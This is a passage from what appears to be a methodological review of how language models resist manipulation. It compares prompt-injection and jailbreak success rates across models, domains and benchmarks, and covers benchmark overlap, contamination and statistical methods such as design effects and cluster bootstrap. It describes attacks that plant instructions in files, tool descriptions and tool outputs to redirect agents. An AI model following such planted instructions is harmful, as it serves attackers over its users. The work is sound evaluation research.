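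In a larger comparison, *INFUSE* (Nguyen, Guo and colleagues, 2026) tested 19 models as agents with access to a computer's command line, and planted malicious instructions in the files and program outputs the models read. The attacks' success rates ranged from 3.2% to 41.9% across models. They tended to be slightly lower for models that scored higher on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning, but the correlation was weak (−0.28). With 19 models, the true correlation could plausibly lie between about −0.65 and 0.20.

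The length of an agent's runs without an attack was a better predictor, with a correlation of about 0.50. Agents that take more steps may read more of the planted text. An agent that stops early, for instance because it reaches its spending limit, could look resistant without having seen the attack. Within individual models, however, longer runs weren't associated with more failures, so some other difference between the models may explain the correlation.

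*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) reports on a public competition in which people attacked AI agents. Attack success rates ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, and the paper concludes that model family and training matter more than general capability.

Within the Claude 4.5 family, more capable models failed less often, with rates of 0.5% for Opus, 1.0% for Sonnet and 1.3% for Haiku. The three ranked in the same order under Cisco's conversational attacks, although the differences there are small enough to be due to chance. In the GPT-5.4 family, the full model failed on 24.7% of the same attacks, while its two smaller versions failed on 12% to 13%.

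Parameter count does not reliably predict how well a model resists manipulation. In *RIPA* (2026), a study of language models that control robots, Llama 3.3 70B followed every type of planted instruction in all 100 runs. A Llama 3 model with 8 billion parameters never followed a direct order to override its task, but it always followed instructions disguised by line breaks or formatting. The models also differed in family, training and provider, so the study shows only that a large model can be less resistant than a small one.

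*Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (2026) compares three text-scoring models from one family. Attacks that inserted sentences succeeded more often as size rose from 1 to 8 billion parameters, but the 3-billion model was generally the most resistant across attacks. *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026) tested ten models with 1 to 8 billion parameters and found no clear relationship between size and stability under harmless changes to a prompt's surface wording, ordering, examples or framing. The rank correlation was 0.26, which could easily occur by chance with only ten models.

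The main evidence that size helps comes from *Bigger Is Safer* (2026), which gave 21 models worked examples with some of the labels flipped. Models with more capacity tolerated a larger share of wrong labels before their accuracy fell below 70%. This measure favours capable models, though, because a model that scores below 70% even with correct labels is counted as having no tolerance. Flipping labels in examples is also a different manipulation from putting a false claim in the evidence.

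Reasoning often helps models resist manipulation, but not always. In *Measuring Epistemic Resilience of LLMs Under Misleading Medical Context* (2026), Zhou and colleagues tested four models at two levels of reasoning effort. The table also includes results for gpt-6-luna in chat and for Grok.

| Model | Attack | Less reasoning | More reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.1 Fast | Conversational jailbreaks | 88.3% | 43.5% |
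| gpt-6-luna | Searched text | 76.5% | 59.9% |
| GPT-5.4 | One false medical claim | 39.6% | 36.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | One false medical claim | 42.6% | 39.9% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | One false medical claim | 61.7% | 65.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | One false medical claim | 37.5% | 54.0% |

With reasoning, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite became more accurate on unaltered questions, rising from 71.0% to 77.6%, but also much easier to mislead. The questions it newly answered correctly may have been easy to flip, but even if all of them flipped, the attack success rate on the other questions would still have risen from 37.5% to about 50%. The model may have used its reasoning to work out the consequences of the false claim instead of questioning it. That would fit the finding that a forged software result worked better on gpt-6-luna when it could reason.

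In *Consistency of Large Reasoning Models Under Multi-Turn Attacks*, Li, Krishnan and Padman (2026) challenged the answers of nine reasoning models over several turns. Most resisted the challenges better than non-reasoning models did. Misleading suggestions got all nine to change answers, while social pressure affected only some.

### Predicting failure rates from ordinary behaviour

If no single property predicts resistance, a model's similarity to others that researchers have already tested might. Helm and colleagues sent the same prompts to 82 models from 24 providers and converted each response into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. For two models and *m* prompts, the distance between them is

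*D* = √((*d*₁² + *d*₂² + … + *d*ₘ²) / *m*),

where each *d* is the distance between the two models' responses to one prompt. They then placed the models on a map that preserves these distances as well as possible, and predicted a new model's jailbreak success rate from its five nearest neighbours.

The method worked best when combined with a direct count of successful jailbreaks on the same prompts. With 50 prompts, the combination scored 0.94 at identifying the most vulnerable quarter of models. The score measures how well a method finds vulnerable models while avoiding false alarms, where 1 is perfect and guessing would give about 0.25. Harmless prompts produced maps about as useful as those from a typical harmful category, so the similarity between models reflects more than whether they refuse the same requests.

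Adding similarity to direct counting helps most when there are very few prompts. It reduced the average error by about 5 points with five prompts, 2 points with ten and 0.3 points with 50. With ten or more prompts, a simpler method that gives each model one general susceptibility level and each prompt one strength level was also more accurate than similarity alone. Similarity is therefore useful for deciding which of many systems to test first. For a single system, 50 direct tests give nearly the same estimate of its failure rate with or without similarity, and neither method was designed to predict which attacks will succeed.

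## Comparing decision domains

Reported failure rates differ widely between domains, but most studies represent a domain with only one or two sets of test items, and these sets differ in much more than subject. The ranking of domains by failure rate often changes with the items, the number of attempts or the measure of success. Differences between types of task change less with these choices.

### The items that represent a domain

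Basu and Chakraborty (2026), in *When Names Change Verdicts*, ran the broadest comparison, with 11 models and 10 domains. They wrote pairs of short cases that differ in one detail. A demographic change swaps a person's name, an authority change swaps a source's credentials, and a framing change restates the same fact, for example as 5% of patients dying instead of 95% surviving. The flip rate is the share of pairs on which the model's decision changes.

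This rate measures inconsistency rather than induced error, because the cases have no set correct answer, a flip in either direction counts, and nobody searched for wording that would mislead the models. The table shows results for five of the ten domains.

| Domain | Demographic | Authority | Framing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finance | 4.7% | 22.6% | 20.4% |
| Hiring | 2.7% | 10.9% | 4.5% |
| Content moderation | 4.7% | 6.5% | 6.6% |
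| Criminal justice | 3.7% | 2.8% | 1.8% |
| Education | 0.0% | 0.9% | 0.0% |
| Mean of all ten | 2.2% | 5.8% | 5.0% |

Changing only punctuation or a single synonym flipped about 5% of decisions, so most of these rates are no higher than noise. Finance raises the averages substantially, and without it the mean falls to 3.9% for authority and 3.3% for framing.

The finance rates are uncertain. Each model decided only ten cases for each combination of domain and change, so the 22.6% comes from about 106 decisions. The published interval of 15.7% to 31.5% treats those decisions as independent. If every model received the same ten cases, two or three sensitive cases could account for the whole rate.

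Some of the finance flips may also be reasonable. In the published example, the same "strong buy" rating comes either from a bank's top-rated analyst or from a retail investor's blog. An investor could sensibly give the analyst more weight. This objection doesn't apply to the framing changes if they restate the same facts.

Flip rates in each domain changed when the models only extracted facts from each case and a fixed program made the decision. Education, which had almost no flips before, now had the highest rates of any domain (12.2% for authority attacks and 16.3% for framing attacks). Finance fell to about 10% for both, and hiring fell to zero.

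In the other test, Basu and Chakraborty built criminal justice cases from real US court records instead of inventing them. GPT-5.2 flipped on 14.0% of the authority changes and 16.0% of the framing changes, compared with 2.8% and 1.8% for all 11 models on the invented cases. GPT-5.2 was slightly more consistent than the average model across the ten domains, so the increase is more likely due to the real cases than to the difference in models, although each of the new rates comes from only 50 pairs.

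The choice of task matters at least as much. Jev gave the attacker's chosen answer 3% to 9% of the time on three of the 16 tasks that Birur and colleagues attacked: routing a complaint, identifying its subject and naming the type of a contract clause. On two other tasks, the attacks usually succeeded against every model they tested. They succeeded 83% to 100% of the time when the model had to pick which file a software fix had changed, and 73% to 100% when it had to pick which part of a version number a release had changed.

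The three resistant tasks come from customer support and law, and the two weak ones from engineering and product releases. The difference probably comes from whether the input contains the facts needed to answer, rather than from the subject. Birur and colleagues point out that a complaint or a clause contains these facts, so a false note has to contradict them. A bug report usually doesn't say which file the fix will change, so a note that names a plausible file seems to add information. Some of these failures may therefore not be induced errors, because a careful person who saw only the altered report might believe the note too.

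### Difficulty and refusals

*AdversaRiskQA* (Szelestey, Snelders and colleagues, 2026) tested six models on questions that open with a confident false statement about health, finance or law. Each domain has basic and advanced items. A judge model decided whether each response would make a reader realise that the statement was false. The table shows the average failure rate across the six models. The last two columns leave out every item on which any model gave an empty or otherwise unusable response.

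| Domain | Basic, all items | Advanced, all items | Basic, usable items | Advanced, usable items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Health | 20.5% | 35.3% | 10.0% | 21.5% |
| Finance | 8.3% | 28.3% | 1.8% | 21.7% |
| Law | 30.0% | 24.0% | 22.4% | 11.9% |

Law has the highest failure rate of the three domains on basic items and the lowest on advanced ones, so its rank depends on which difficulty level is tested. When both levels are weighted equally, the domains' failure rates on usable items differ by only about 5 points, while the gap between basic and advanced finance questions is 20 points.

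The labels "basic" and "advanced" may not mean the same thing in each domain. The health items come from fact-checked medical claims, the law items from a question-and-answer site, and the finance items from textbooks and facts generated by GPT-5. Szelestey and colleagues suggest that basic law questions may touch on popular legal myths that the models learned in training. A model's accuracy without the false statement would better indicate difficulty, but the researchers chose not to measure it. Their results therefore can't distinguish errors caused by the false statement from errors the models would have made without it.

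Unusable responses also inflate the rates by different amounts across domains. The failed law responses often concerned police powers or criminal liability, and Szelestey and colleagues think that safety mechanisms caused many of them. Most failures in finance looked like formatting problems. In the results for all items, a refusal to discuss resisting arrest counts as a failure even though the model hasn't accepted a false claim about it. Removing the affected items shrinks the sample, and the published percentages imply that only 225 of the 400 items remained. Decision models avoid this problem because they can't refuse.

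Some of the remaining failures are weak evidence that a model was misled. One finance item pairs a false claim about a measure of solvency with a question about what a high debt-to-equity ratio indicates. A model can answer correctly without mentioning the false claim, and all six models failed the item. A domain with more items of this kind will have a higher failure rate for that reason alone.

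### The number of possible answers

Menu size can create a domain difference by simple arithmetic. Suppose that an attacker can force each wrong answer with probability 0.7, independently of the others. With *m* answers on the menu, *m* − 1 of them are wrong, so

probability of forcing at least one wrong answer = 1 − 0.3^(*m* − 1), and

probability of forcing every wrong answer = 0.7^(*m* − 1).

| Answers on the menu | One chosen wrong answer | At least one wrong answer | Every wrong answer |
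|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 70% | 70% | 70% |
| 3 | 70% | 91% | 49% |
| 6 | 70% | 99.8% | 17% |
| 9 | 70% | over 99.9% | 6% |

The domain and the attacker's skill are the same in every row. If a study used yes/no questions for medicine and nine-answer questions for law, law would look far more vulnerable when measured by the share of items with at least one forced error, but far less vulnerable when measured by the share on which the attacker has full choice. The success rate for one chosen answer would be the same in both domains.

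Birur and colleagues' results partly follow this pattern. On JEV 1.14, their search could force every wrong answer on 21 of 44 items with two wrong answers, but on only 2 of 105 items with five or more. On gpt-6-luna, it could do so on 37 of 43 items with two wrong answers and 66 of 103 with five or more.

The number of answer options is only part of the cause. On JEV 1.14, the search forced the single wrong answer on 8 of 30 two-answer items, a lower share than on the three-answer items. The three-answer group includes the version-number task, which is easy to attack on every model. The group with the most options includes the three tasks on which Jev was most resistant.

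Wrong answers on the same item aren't independent. Overall, the search got gpt-6-luna to give the chosen wrong answer 88.2% of the time. If each success were independent, the search would have forced every wrong answer on about 47% of the items with the longest menus. It did so on 64%, which suggests that on some items the model is easy to push towards any wrong answer.

The success rate for forcing a chosen answer still depends partly on how many answers are available. A longer list may contain more implausible answers, which are harder to force and lower the average.

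### A gap that depends on the model

Hu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *The One-Pixel of Reasoning*, compared medicine with cybersecurity on 18 models. The medical items ask a yes, no or maybe question about a study's abstract. The cybersecurity items ask whether a piece of code is vulnerable, and in half of them it is. The attack adds one sentence intended to be true but to weaken the link between the evidence and the conclusion. In one case, a true statement that some code writes safely to memory led a model to call the code safe, although its flaw was something else.

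The next table shows the share of initially correct answers that changed after one try and after up to ten tries. Open-weight models are those whose parameters anyone can download.

| Models | Tries | Medicine | Cybersecurity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eight proprietary models | 1 | 18.6% | 24.1% |
| Eight proprietary models | 10 | 57.8% | 51.9% |
| Ten open-weight models | 1 | 25.8% | 60.4% |
| Ten open-weight models | 10 | 66.8% | 93.1% |

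With ten tries, proprietary models are weaker in medicine than in cybersecurity, while open-weight models are weaker in cybersecurity. For proprietary models, which domain is weaker also depends on the number of tries. Averaging over all 18 models would hide both patterns.

Two Phi models trained for reasoning failed more often than their ordinary counterparts in medicine, by 22 and 5 points, but less often in cybersecurity, by 8 to 9 points. DeepSeek-R1 models, which are also trained to reason, failed more often in both domains than Qwen2.5 models of the same size. These pairs also differ in other parts of their training, so reasoning may not be the cause.

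The large gap for open-weight models may arise because they were little better than guessing before the attack. They judged 54.4% of the code correctly on average, when guessing would give 50%. Many of their correct answers probably came from luck or a bias toward one answer, and so were easy to flip. Qwen2.5-7B, for example, recognised only 31 of the 500 vulnerable pieces of code because it called nearly everything safe.

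Low accuracy doesn't always lead to a high attack success rate. GPT-4.1-nano and GPT-4.1-mini had similarly low accuracy on code (52.0% and 54.0%), but the attack changed 51.2% and 39.8% of their correct answers, compared with at least 80.4% for every open-weight model.

### Evidence format, clear answers and the attacker's knowledge

Evidence may be easier or harder to manipulate depending on its length and how technical it is, and its format usually changes with the domain. Hu and colleagues put the added sentence in the medical abstract, where it looked like any other sentence. In cybersecurity, they supplied it as a separate analyst's note, and the unattacked items had no notes. The presence of a note could therefore affect the decision, regardless of its content.

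A smaller experiment on GPT-5.6-luna suggests how much accounting for the effect of neutral text can change a comparison between domains. With three tries on 100 items per domain, the attack changed 55% of medical answers and 37% of cybersecurity answers. Sentences that neutrally restated part of the evidence changed 11% and 28%, respectively. The attack's rate was therefore 44 percentage points higher than neutral text's in medicine but only 9 points higher in cybersecurity, and the 9-point difference could be due to chance. Subtracting the neutral-text rates widens the gap between the domains from 18 points to 35.

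In the study by Birur and colleagues, the only sales and commerce task is to assign companies to industries, and the dataset had cut off the evidence in all 15 of its items. The results for that domain may reflect the missing text as much as the subject matter.

Domains also differ in how clear the correct answer is. Code has no middle answer, but where "maybe" is an option, a true remark about a small sample could reasonably move a careful reader to it from "yes". Hu and colleagues count that change as a successful attack.

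Broad categories of task are also hard to compare. Li, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Cannot Reliably Judge (Yet?)*, test models that grade other models' work in text, code and knowledge. A mathematics problem has a definite answer, while one translation may be only slightly better than another. The categories also combine different fields, with physics, chemistry and law all counted as knowledge. There are 600 translations but only 56 logic problems, so at a success rate of 50% the margin of error is about 4 percentage points for the translations and 13 for the logic problems.

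Finally, the attack writer may have more knowledge of one field than another. Hu and colleagues used GPT-5.6-luna to write every sentence. Its accuracy was similar in the two domains (73.5% in medicine and 70.7% in cybersecurity), and it was given the correct answers, so a lack of knowledge is unlikely to explain much of the gap. But when the same model checked the sentences that had worked against it, it marked 11.9% of those in medicine and 4.2% of those in cybersecurity as unsupported by the source. Excluding those cases lowers its failure rate from 59.6% to 52.5% in medicine and from 57.6% to 55.2% in cybersecurity, which reverses the order of the domains. The adjusted rates are slightly too low, because the search stopped at the first success and a later sentence might have worked without an unsupported claim.

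### Matching and standardisation

Matching compares only items that are alike in everything but domain. A medical item with three answers, short evidence and a confident initial decision would be paired with a legal item that has the same features. Items without a match are excluded, so the result may not represent either domain well.

Standardisation keeps all the items. Researchers divide each domain's items into the same *k* groups, calculate the success rate in each group, and average the rates with the same weights for every domain:

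standardised ASR(*d*) = *w*₁ × ASR(*d*, 1) + … + *w*ₖ × ASR(*d*, *k*),

where *d* is the domain and the weights *w* sum to 1.

GPT-4.1-nano's attack success rate depends heavily on how vulnerable and harmless code are weighted. The model initially judged 27 vulnerable and 493 harmless pieces of code correctly. The attack changed 92.6% of its answers on the vulnerable code and 48.9% on the harmless code. The ordinary success rate is 51.2%, close to the rate for harmless code, because harmless code makes up 95% of these items. The test set contains equal numbers of each, so it is natural to average the two rates, which gives about 71%.

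Applying the same calculation to all 18 models raises the proprietary models' average in cybersecurity from 51.9% to about 58%, level with their 57.8% in medicine. The open-weight models' average rises from 93.1% to about 94%, still far above their 66.8% in medicine. The reversal between the two groups therefore disappears. The adjustment is rough because some models' rates for vulnerable code come from about 30 items, and Hu and colleagues don't break down the medical results by correct answer.

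Neither method works if the domains don't overlap on the feature in question. Every medical item in this study has three possible answers and every cybersecurity item has two, so no weighting can separate the effect of the domain from that of the number of answers. Researchers could separate them by writing new items that pose the same decision in several fields, with the same rule, answer options and strength of evidence. For example, one version might compare a blood test result with a threshold, and another might compare a borrower's debt with a threshold.

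Comparing fields would also require several test sets per field. In the study of misleading medical claims, average success rates differed by up to 11 points between the large question sets, even though all of them were medical. A 10-point gap between two fields with one test set each could therefore come entirely from the choice of test set.

### Which differences remain

The gap between medicine and cybersecurity on open-weight models holds up against most of these objections. It is at least 26 points with either one or ten tries, and equal weighting doesn't reduce it. The number of answer options should narrow the gap, because the medical items have two wrong answers and the cybersecurity items only one. It is unclear how much of the gap comes from the models' poor understanding of the code, and whether another set of cybersecurity questions would produce the same gap.

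The difference between tasks is even larger in the study by Birur and colleagues. Jev failed at most 9% of the time on complaints and contract clauses, and at least 83% of the time on the changed file. Both rates come from the same attack method and count a failure only when the model gives the chosen wrong answer. The gap of more than 70 points is too large to be chance, even with 15 items per task. It is better evidence that failure rates depend on how far the material settles the answer than that they depend on whether the field is law or engineering.

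Finance's high flip rates have weaker support. They stayed above the noise level when a fixed program made the decisions, which is some evidence that the result from the original ten cases wasn't due to chance. But investment advice often has no single correct answer, so the rates may show only that models are inconsistent when the options are close.

The other differences are unreliable. The 6-point gap for proprietary models disappears with equal weighting, the ranking of health, finance and law changes with difficulty, and the low rates in criminal justice did not persist in cases built from real records.

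## Handling overlapping test sets and repeated items

Comparisons of attacks, models and domains all count items, and the same item often counts more than once. Test items can overlap in four ways:

- Every attack and every model faces the same items. This helps, because a difference between two results can't come from the choice of items.
- Attacks or models share only some of their items. This can mislead, because the other items may be easier for one side.
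- A benchmark (a published test set) contains items from an older one. Researchers who report both may count one finding as two confirmations.
- Test items also appear in a model's training data, or in the data that someone used to develop the attack or a defence. Results on those items are a poor guide to results on new ones.

### Partly shared items

Suppose attacks A and B each succeed on 80% of easy items and 20% of hard ones. Researchers run both on 50 shared items, half easy and half hard. They also run only A on 50 more easy items and only B on 50 more hard ones.

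| Items | Attack A | Attack B |
|---|---|---|
| 50 shared items | 25 successes (50%) | 25 successes (50%) |
| 50 items of its own | 40 successes (80%) | 10 successes (20%) |
| All 100 items | 65% | 35% |

The 30-point gap comes entirely from the mix of items. Testing more items in the same proportions would leave the gap at 30 points and shrink the margin of error, so the false finding would look more certain.

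Researchers can avoid the error by comparing the attacks only on the shared items. If they know which items are easy, they can instead keep all the data and give easy and hard items equal weight, as when standardising domains. Both methods give 50% for each attack.

Test sets also partly overlap when researchers attack only the items that each model answers correctly without an attack. In the study by Birur and colleagues, all seven models share 641 combinations of item and wrong answer. These make up 90% of GLiNER2.5's total but only 65% of JEV 1.14's, so about a third of the combinations behind JEV 1.14's success rate come from items that at least one other model got wrong.

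The published totals limit how large the resulting bias can be. The search succeeded on about 311 combinations for JEV 1.14. Even if all 311 were among the shared combinations, its rate there would be 49%, against at least 99% for GLiNER2.5, so the large gap between these two models is real. The 12-point gap between clef and strands-2B is less certain. On the shared combinations, clef's rate could be as low as 54% and strands-2B's as high as 81%. These extremes are unlikely, but only results for individual items can rule them out.

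### Benchmarks that borrow from one another

Documented cases of test sets reusing each other's items come mostly from jailbreak research, which has relied on a few public collections of harmful requests. *JailbreakBench* (2024) took 18 of its 100 harmful requests from the older AdvBench and 27 from TDC and HarmBench, and added 55 of its own. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) explains that TDC was a 2023 competition dataset that later became part of HarmBench. A study that reports results on AdvBench, HarmBench and JailbreakBench therefore has fewer than three independent sets of requests.

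Reusing requests across benchmarks does less harm if the claim concerns only those requests. Running a new attack on old requests still gives new information about the attack. Reuse is a problem when researchers cite agreement between benchmarks that share requests as evidence that a result holds for harmful requests in general. JailbreakBench lists the source of every request, so researchers could check its 55 original requests separately. With only 55 items, however, the margin of error is about 13 percentage points at a success rate of 50%.

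Several tests in one study can also share all their requests. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) lists its attack benchmarks separately, but at least three of them use the same 100 JailbreakBench requests. One replays stored attacks from six methods, for 600 cases. Another pairs each request with each of 16 texts, for 1,600 cases, and a third runs the PAIR jailbreak with 12 attempts per request. If a model happens to handle those 100 requests unusually well, it will score well on all three. The benchmarks also count attempts differently, so a difference between two of their scores doesn't isolate the effect of the attack.

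Even a single benchmark can contain many versions of the same request. *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks* (2024) found that 24 of AdvBench's 520 requests are for bomb-making instructions. A model that learned to refuse just that topic could improve its score by almost 5 percentage points.

Other benchmarks create many cases by combining a small set of parts. InjecAgent, which tests agents with commands planted in tool results, has 1,054 cases made by combining 62 attacker tasks with 17 user tasks, according to *Talk is (Not) Cheap* (Iyer, Jamshidi and colleagues, 2026). The benchmark is therefore much weaker evidence about new user tasks than its size suggests.

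Benchmarks can overlap in their attacks as well as their requests. Iyer and colleagues at the security vendor Palo Alto Networks sorted attacks into 24 categories by the attacker's goal and the defence the attack gets around. HarmBench covered every category that AdvBench, JailbreakBench and StrongREJECT covered. Repetition can also be hard to spot when one attack has several names. The attack GCG appears under 29 names across 376 papers.

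Iyer and colleagues also say that HarmBench, InjecAgent and AgentDojo have no categories in common, but their own table lists InjecAgent and AgentDojo under the same two categories. Researchers can therefore use InjecAgent and AgentDojo to partly check each other's results, but HarmBench can't confirm either because it tests different attacks.

Some collections share few prompts. When Chang and colleagues combined prompts from seven public sources, including HarmBench and StrongREJECT, they removed only two duplicates between sources out of 6,532 prompts. Reworded versions of the same request may have remained.

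### Items seen in training or development

A model may refuse a harmful request because its developers trained it on that request. Chang and colleagues faced this problem because their safety-training data included jailbreaks collected from the internet, some of which also appeared in their test prompts.

The overlap test used 8-grams, which are runs of eight consecutive tokens (words or pieces of words). It removed a test prompt if more than half of the prompt's tokens fell in 8-grams shared with a single user message in the training data. For example, a 40-token prompt would be removed if 25 of its tokens fell in such 8-grams. A prompt with fewer than eight tokens has no 8-grams, so a separate check looked for exact matches.

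The two checks removed 194 prompts. Chang and colleagues then removed every remaining prompt that shared a jailbreak template with one of these, another 46 in total. This step matters because a model that has seen a template with one request may recognise it with another. All but 16 of the removed prompts were human-written jailbreaks from HarmBench.

The 8-gram test wrongly matched some short harmful prompts to harmless training messages, because one shared phrase can cover most of a short prompt. It also can't detect paraphrases. The WildJailbreak collection supplied both training examples and test prompts, so the prompts that passed may still resemble the training data in style.

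Outsiders can rarely apply such a test to commercial models, because they don't have the training data. They can compare a model's results on old items with its results on newly written ones, as with memorised attacks, although the new items may be easier or harder.

An attack can look stronger than it is when it is tested on the same items used to develop it. Chouldechova and colleagues note that the requests used to build a jailbreak may or may not include the ones used to score it. This overlap is not a problem if the attacker searches for new text for each item, as in the study by Birur and colleagues, because searching on the test item is part of the attack. But if the claim is that one text works on many items, researchers have to test it on items that were not used to choose it.

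*WildTeaming at Scale* (2024) chose its attack settings on 41 of HarmBench's 200 standard requests and reported final results on the other 159. Such a split fully separates tuning from testing only if near-duplicates are in the same set. For example, splitting AdvBench at random in the same proportions would put about five of its bomb-making requests in the development set and about 19 in the test set.

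Overlap also affects tests of defences. *AdaSteer* (2025) describes a defence built with requests from AdvBench, TDC, JailbreakBench and a fourth collection. HarmBench isn't one of the four, but it absorbed TDC, so it would be a poor independent test of the defence.

Researchers can also overestimate an attack's success rate by using the same responses to choose the attack and to score it, because a prompt may rank among a model's most effective partly through lucky samples. Chang and colleagues avoided this by using half of a model's responses to choose the most effective tenth of prompts and the other half to measure those prompts' success.

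### Why several attacks on one item aren't independent

Even if every attack and model is tested on the same items, and none of those items was used in training or development, attacks on the same item tend to have similar outcomes. An ambiguous complaint may be easy to push into any of five wrong queues, while all five attempts may fail on a clear one. Ten attacks on these two complaints therefore provide much less information about complaints in general than one attack on each of ten complaints.

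Results from the same item are also dependent for JEV 1.14, as they were for gpt-6-luna on long menus. If every attack had succeeded independently at the overall rate of 31.6%, the search would have forced every wrong answer on about 15 of the 238 items and no wrong answer on about 66. The actual numbers were 48 and 95. Some tasks are much easier to attack than others, which explains part of the difference but also makes results from the same item alike.

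The design effect estimates how much this dependence increases the variance of a success rate:

design effect = 1 + (*m* − 1) × *ρ*,

where *m* is the average number of results per item and *ρ* is the correlation between results from the same item. If *ρ* is 0, results from the same item are no more alike than results from different items. If *ρ* is 1, they are always identical. The margin of error grows by the square root of the design effect.

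The 984 combinations of item and wrong answer for JEV 1.14 came from 238 items, so *m* is about 4.1. Birur and colleagues don't report *ρ*, so the next table shows the result for several assumed values. The effective number is the number of independent results that would give the same precision.

| Assumed *ρ* | Design effect | Effective number of results | 95% interval around 31.6% |
|---|---|---|---|
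| 0 | 1.0 | 984 | ±2.9 points |
| 0.2 | 1.6 | 605 | ±3.7 points |
| 0.5 | 2.6 | 383 | ±4.7 points |
| 1 | 4.1 | 238 | ±5.9 points |

Birur and colleagues use Wilson intervals, which are standard for percentages and treat every combination as independent, so their intervals correspond to the first row.

The formula also assumes that every item supplies the same number of results, but these items have between one and eight wrong answers, and those with many wrong answers supply most of the results. Replacing *m* with an average that weights each item by its number of wrong answers raises *m* to about 5.1 and widens the interval at *ρ* = 0.5 to about ±5.1 points.

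### Comparing two results on the same items

Testing two attacks or models on the same items allows a paired comparison, which removes the effect of differences in difficulty between items. The McNemar test makes this comparison using only the items where the two results differ, because an item where both attacks succeed or both fail doesn't show which attack is stronger.

Birur and colleagues used this test to compare gpt-6-luna's two interfaces. The attack succeeded only through the *Decisions* interface on 178 combinations and only through chat without reasoning on 70. If neither interface were more vulnerable, the 248 disagreements should split about evenly, with 124 each way. The test statistic is

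(178 − 70)² / (178 + 70) = 11,664 / 248 = 47.0.

If there were no real difference, a value above 3.84 would occur only about 5% of the time. The observed split is therefore very unlikely to be due to chance, provided the disagreements are independent.

The combinations of item and wrong answer aren't independent, because one item can supply several of them. Pairing accounts for the link between the two interfaces' results on the same combination, but not for the link between different wrong answers to the same item. A rough correction is to divide the statistic by the design effect, which gives 47.0 / 2.6, or about 18. No item has more than eight wrong answers, so dependence within items can inflate the statistic at most eightfold. Dividing by eight gives 5.9, which is still above the critical value of 3.84.

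The comparison of the two Jev versions is less robust. 107 combinations were broken only on the older version and 57 only on the newer one, which gives a statistic of 15.2. Dividing it by 2.6 leaves 5.9, but dividing it by eight, the worst case, leaves 1.9. The newer version is probably more resistant on items like these, but the published counts alone don't establish that in the worst case.

### Resampling whole items

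With results for individual items, researchers don't need to guess *ρ*. They can estimate the uncertainty by resampling whole items, a method known as the cluster bootstrap:

1. Draw 240 items at random from the original 240, putting each one back after drawing it. Some items will appear several times and others not at all.
2. For each drawn item, keep all its results together, for every wrong answer, attack and model.
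3. Recalculate the success rates, or the difference between two of them, from the drawn items.
4. Repeat this a few thousand times and report the range that contains the middle 95% of the values.

Suppose five attacks all succeed on one item and all fail on another. Resampling the ten results one at a time gives a success rate between 20% and 80% about 98% of the time. Resampling the two items gives 0% a quarter of the time, 50% half the time and 100% a quarter of the time. The wider range better reflects the evidence, because the study has observed only two items. Two items are too few for a usable interval, but the same difference appears in larger samples.

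Resampling whole items also keeps the pairing, since each resample includes or omits both attacks' results on an item together. It handles unequal numbers of wrong answers as well. An alternative is a statistical model with a separate effect for each item, which the section on testing for clusters covers.

Chang and colleagues calculated many of their confidence intervals by resampling prompts 2,000 times, using the same drawn prompts for every model. But 1,212 of their 3,212 jailbreak prompts combine 300 requests with 91 templates, so each template appears about 13 times. Resampling individual prompts treats those that share a template as independent, so the intervals may be too narrow for claims about new templates. Resampling templates, keeping all the prompts from each one together, would address this. Claims that also cover new requests would require resampling both templates and requests.

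The right unit to resample depends on the claim. Resampling prompts shows how much a result could change with other prompts, but not with other models. Chang and colleagues instead resampled the 25 data recipes to get an interval of 0.167 to 0.179 for the 0.173 drop in correlation that came with a new pretraining run.

Similarly, resampling the 240 decision items supports claims only about other items from the same 16 tasks. Generalizing to new tasks requires resampling the tasks, and with just 16, the resulting interval would be unreliable.

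### What to publish about overlap

Chouldechova and colleagues ran their own experiments because logged data from earlier work wasn't detailed enough for their reanalysis. Besides the records needed to recount successes, a study should publish:

- an identifier for each item that stays the same across attacks, models and test sets, along with the benchmark it originally came from;
- identifiers for any reused parts, such as the request, template or user task, and a label for groups of near-duplicates;
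- the number of items that the compared attacks or models share, with success rates on the shared items as well as on all items;
- for each paired comparison, how often both attacks succeeded, neither did, and only one or the other did;
- the items used to develop or tune the attack, the defence and the judge;
- the rule for detecting overlap with training data, the data it covered, the items it removed, and the results with and without them;
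- the unit of resampling and the number of draws, with the code or enough detail to repeat the calculation using a different unit.

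## Testing whether the failures cluster

The two meanings of "failures cluster" need different tests. A statistical model of individual results tests for differences in failure rates, and grouping by vulnerability profile tests for similar patterns of failure. Both methods can mislead if parts of the results table are empty.

### Which cells are filled

Suppose a study runs attack A only on medical items and attack B only on financial ones. For model M in the invented table, it would find success rates of 60% and 14%. The 46-point difference could come from the attacks, the domains or both, and no calculation from these two results can separate them. Adding attack A on financial items would separate the two effects only if the domains differ by the same amount under both attacks. Checking that requires running attack B on medical items too.

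In *Same Payload, Different Channel*, Syed and Yasaei (2026) tested ten open-weight models as agents on 98 cases from three attack families. These plant an instruction in a tool's description, in a tool's output, or in one tool's description to change how the agent uses another tool. They also put each instruction in the user's message, with the same tools available and the same rule for success. They tested all 60 combinations of model, family and placement, with at least 71 scored runs for each.

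A table with every cell filled can still contain an unfair comparison. On the five models whose developers advertise training for tool use, instructions in a tool's description succeeded 53.3% of the time and instructions in a tool's output 6.7%. Syed and Yasaei describe this as the same content in two places, but each case belongs to only one of the two groups. When the instructions came in the user's message instead, the tool-description cases succeeded 60% of the time and the tool-output cases 26%. The tool-description instructions are probably more effective wherever they appear, which would explain part of the 47-point gap.

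### A logistic model with item effects

If *p* is the probability that an attack succeeds on one item, the odds of success are *p* / (1 − *p*). A logistic model adds up effects on the logarithm of the odds:

ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = *μ* + attack + model + domain + attack×model + attack×domain + model×domain + attack×model×domain + *u*

- *μ* is the average log-odds over the whole table.
- The attack, model and domain terms are the main effects. If failures cluster mainly by attack type, the attack terms will be much further apart than the other two sets.
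- The three two-way terms are interactions. The attack×model term, for example, is how much more or less an attack succeeds on one model than the two main effects predict.
- The three-way term allows the attack×model interaction to differ between domains.
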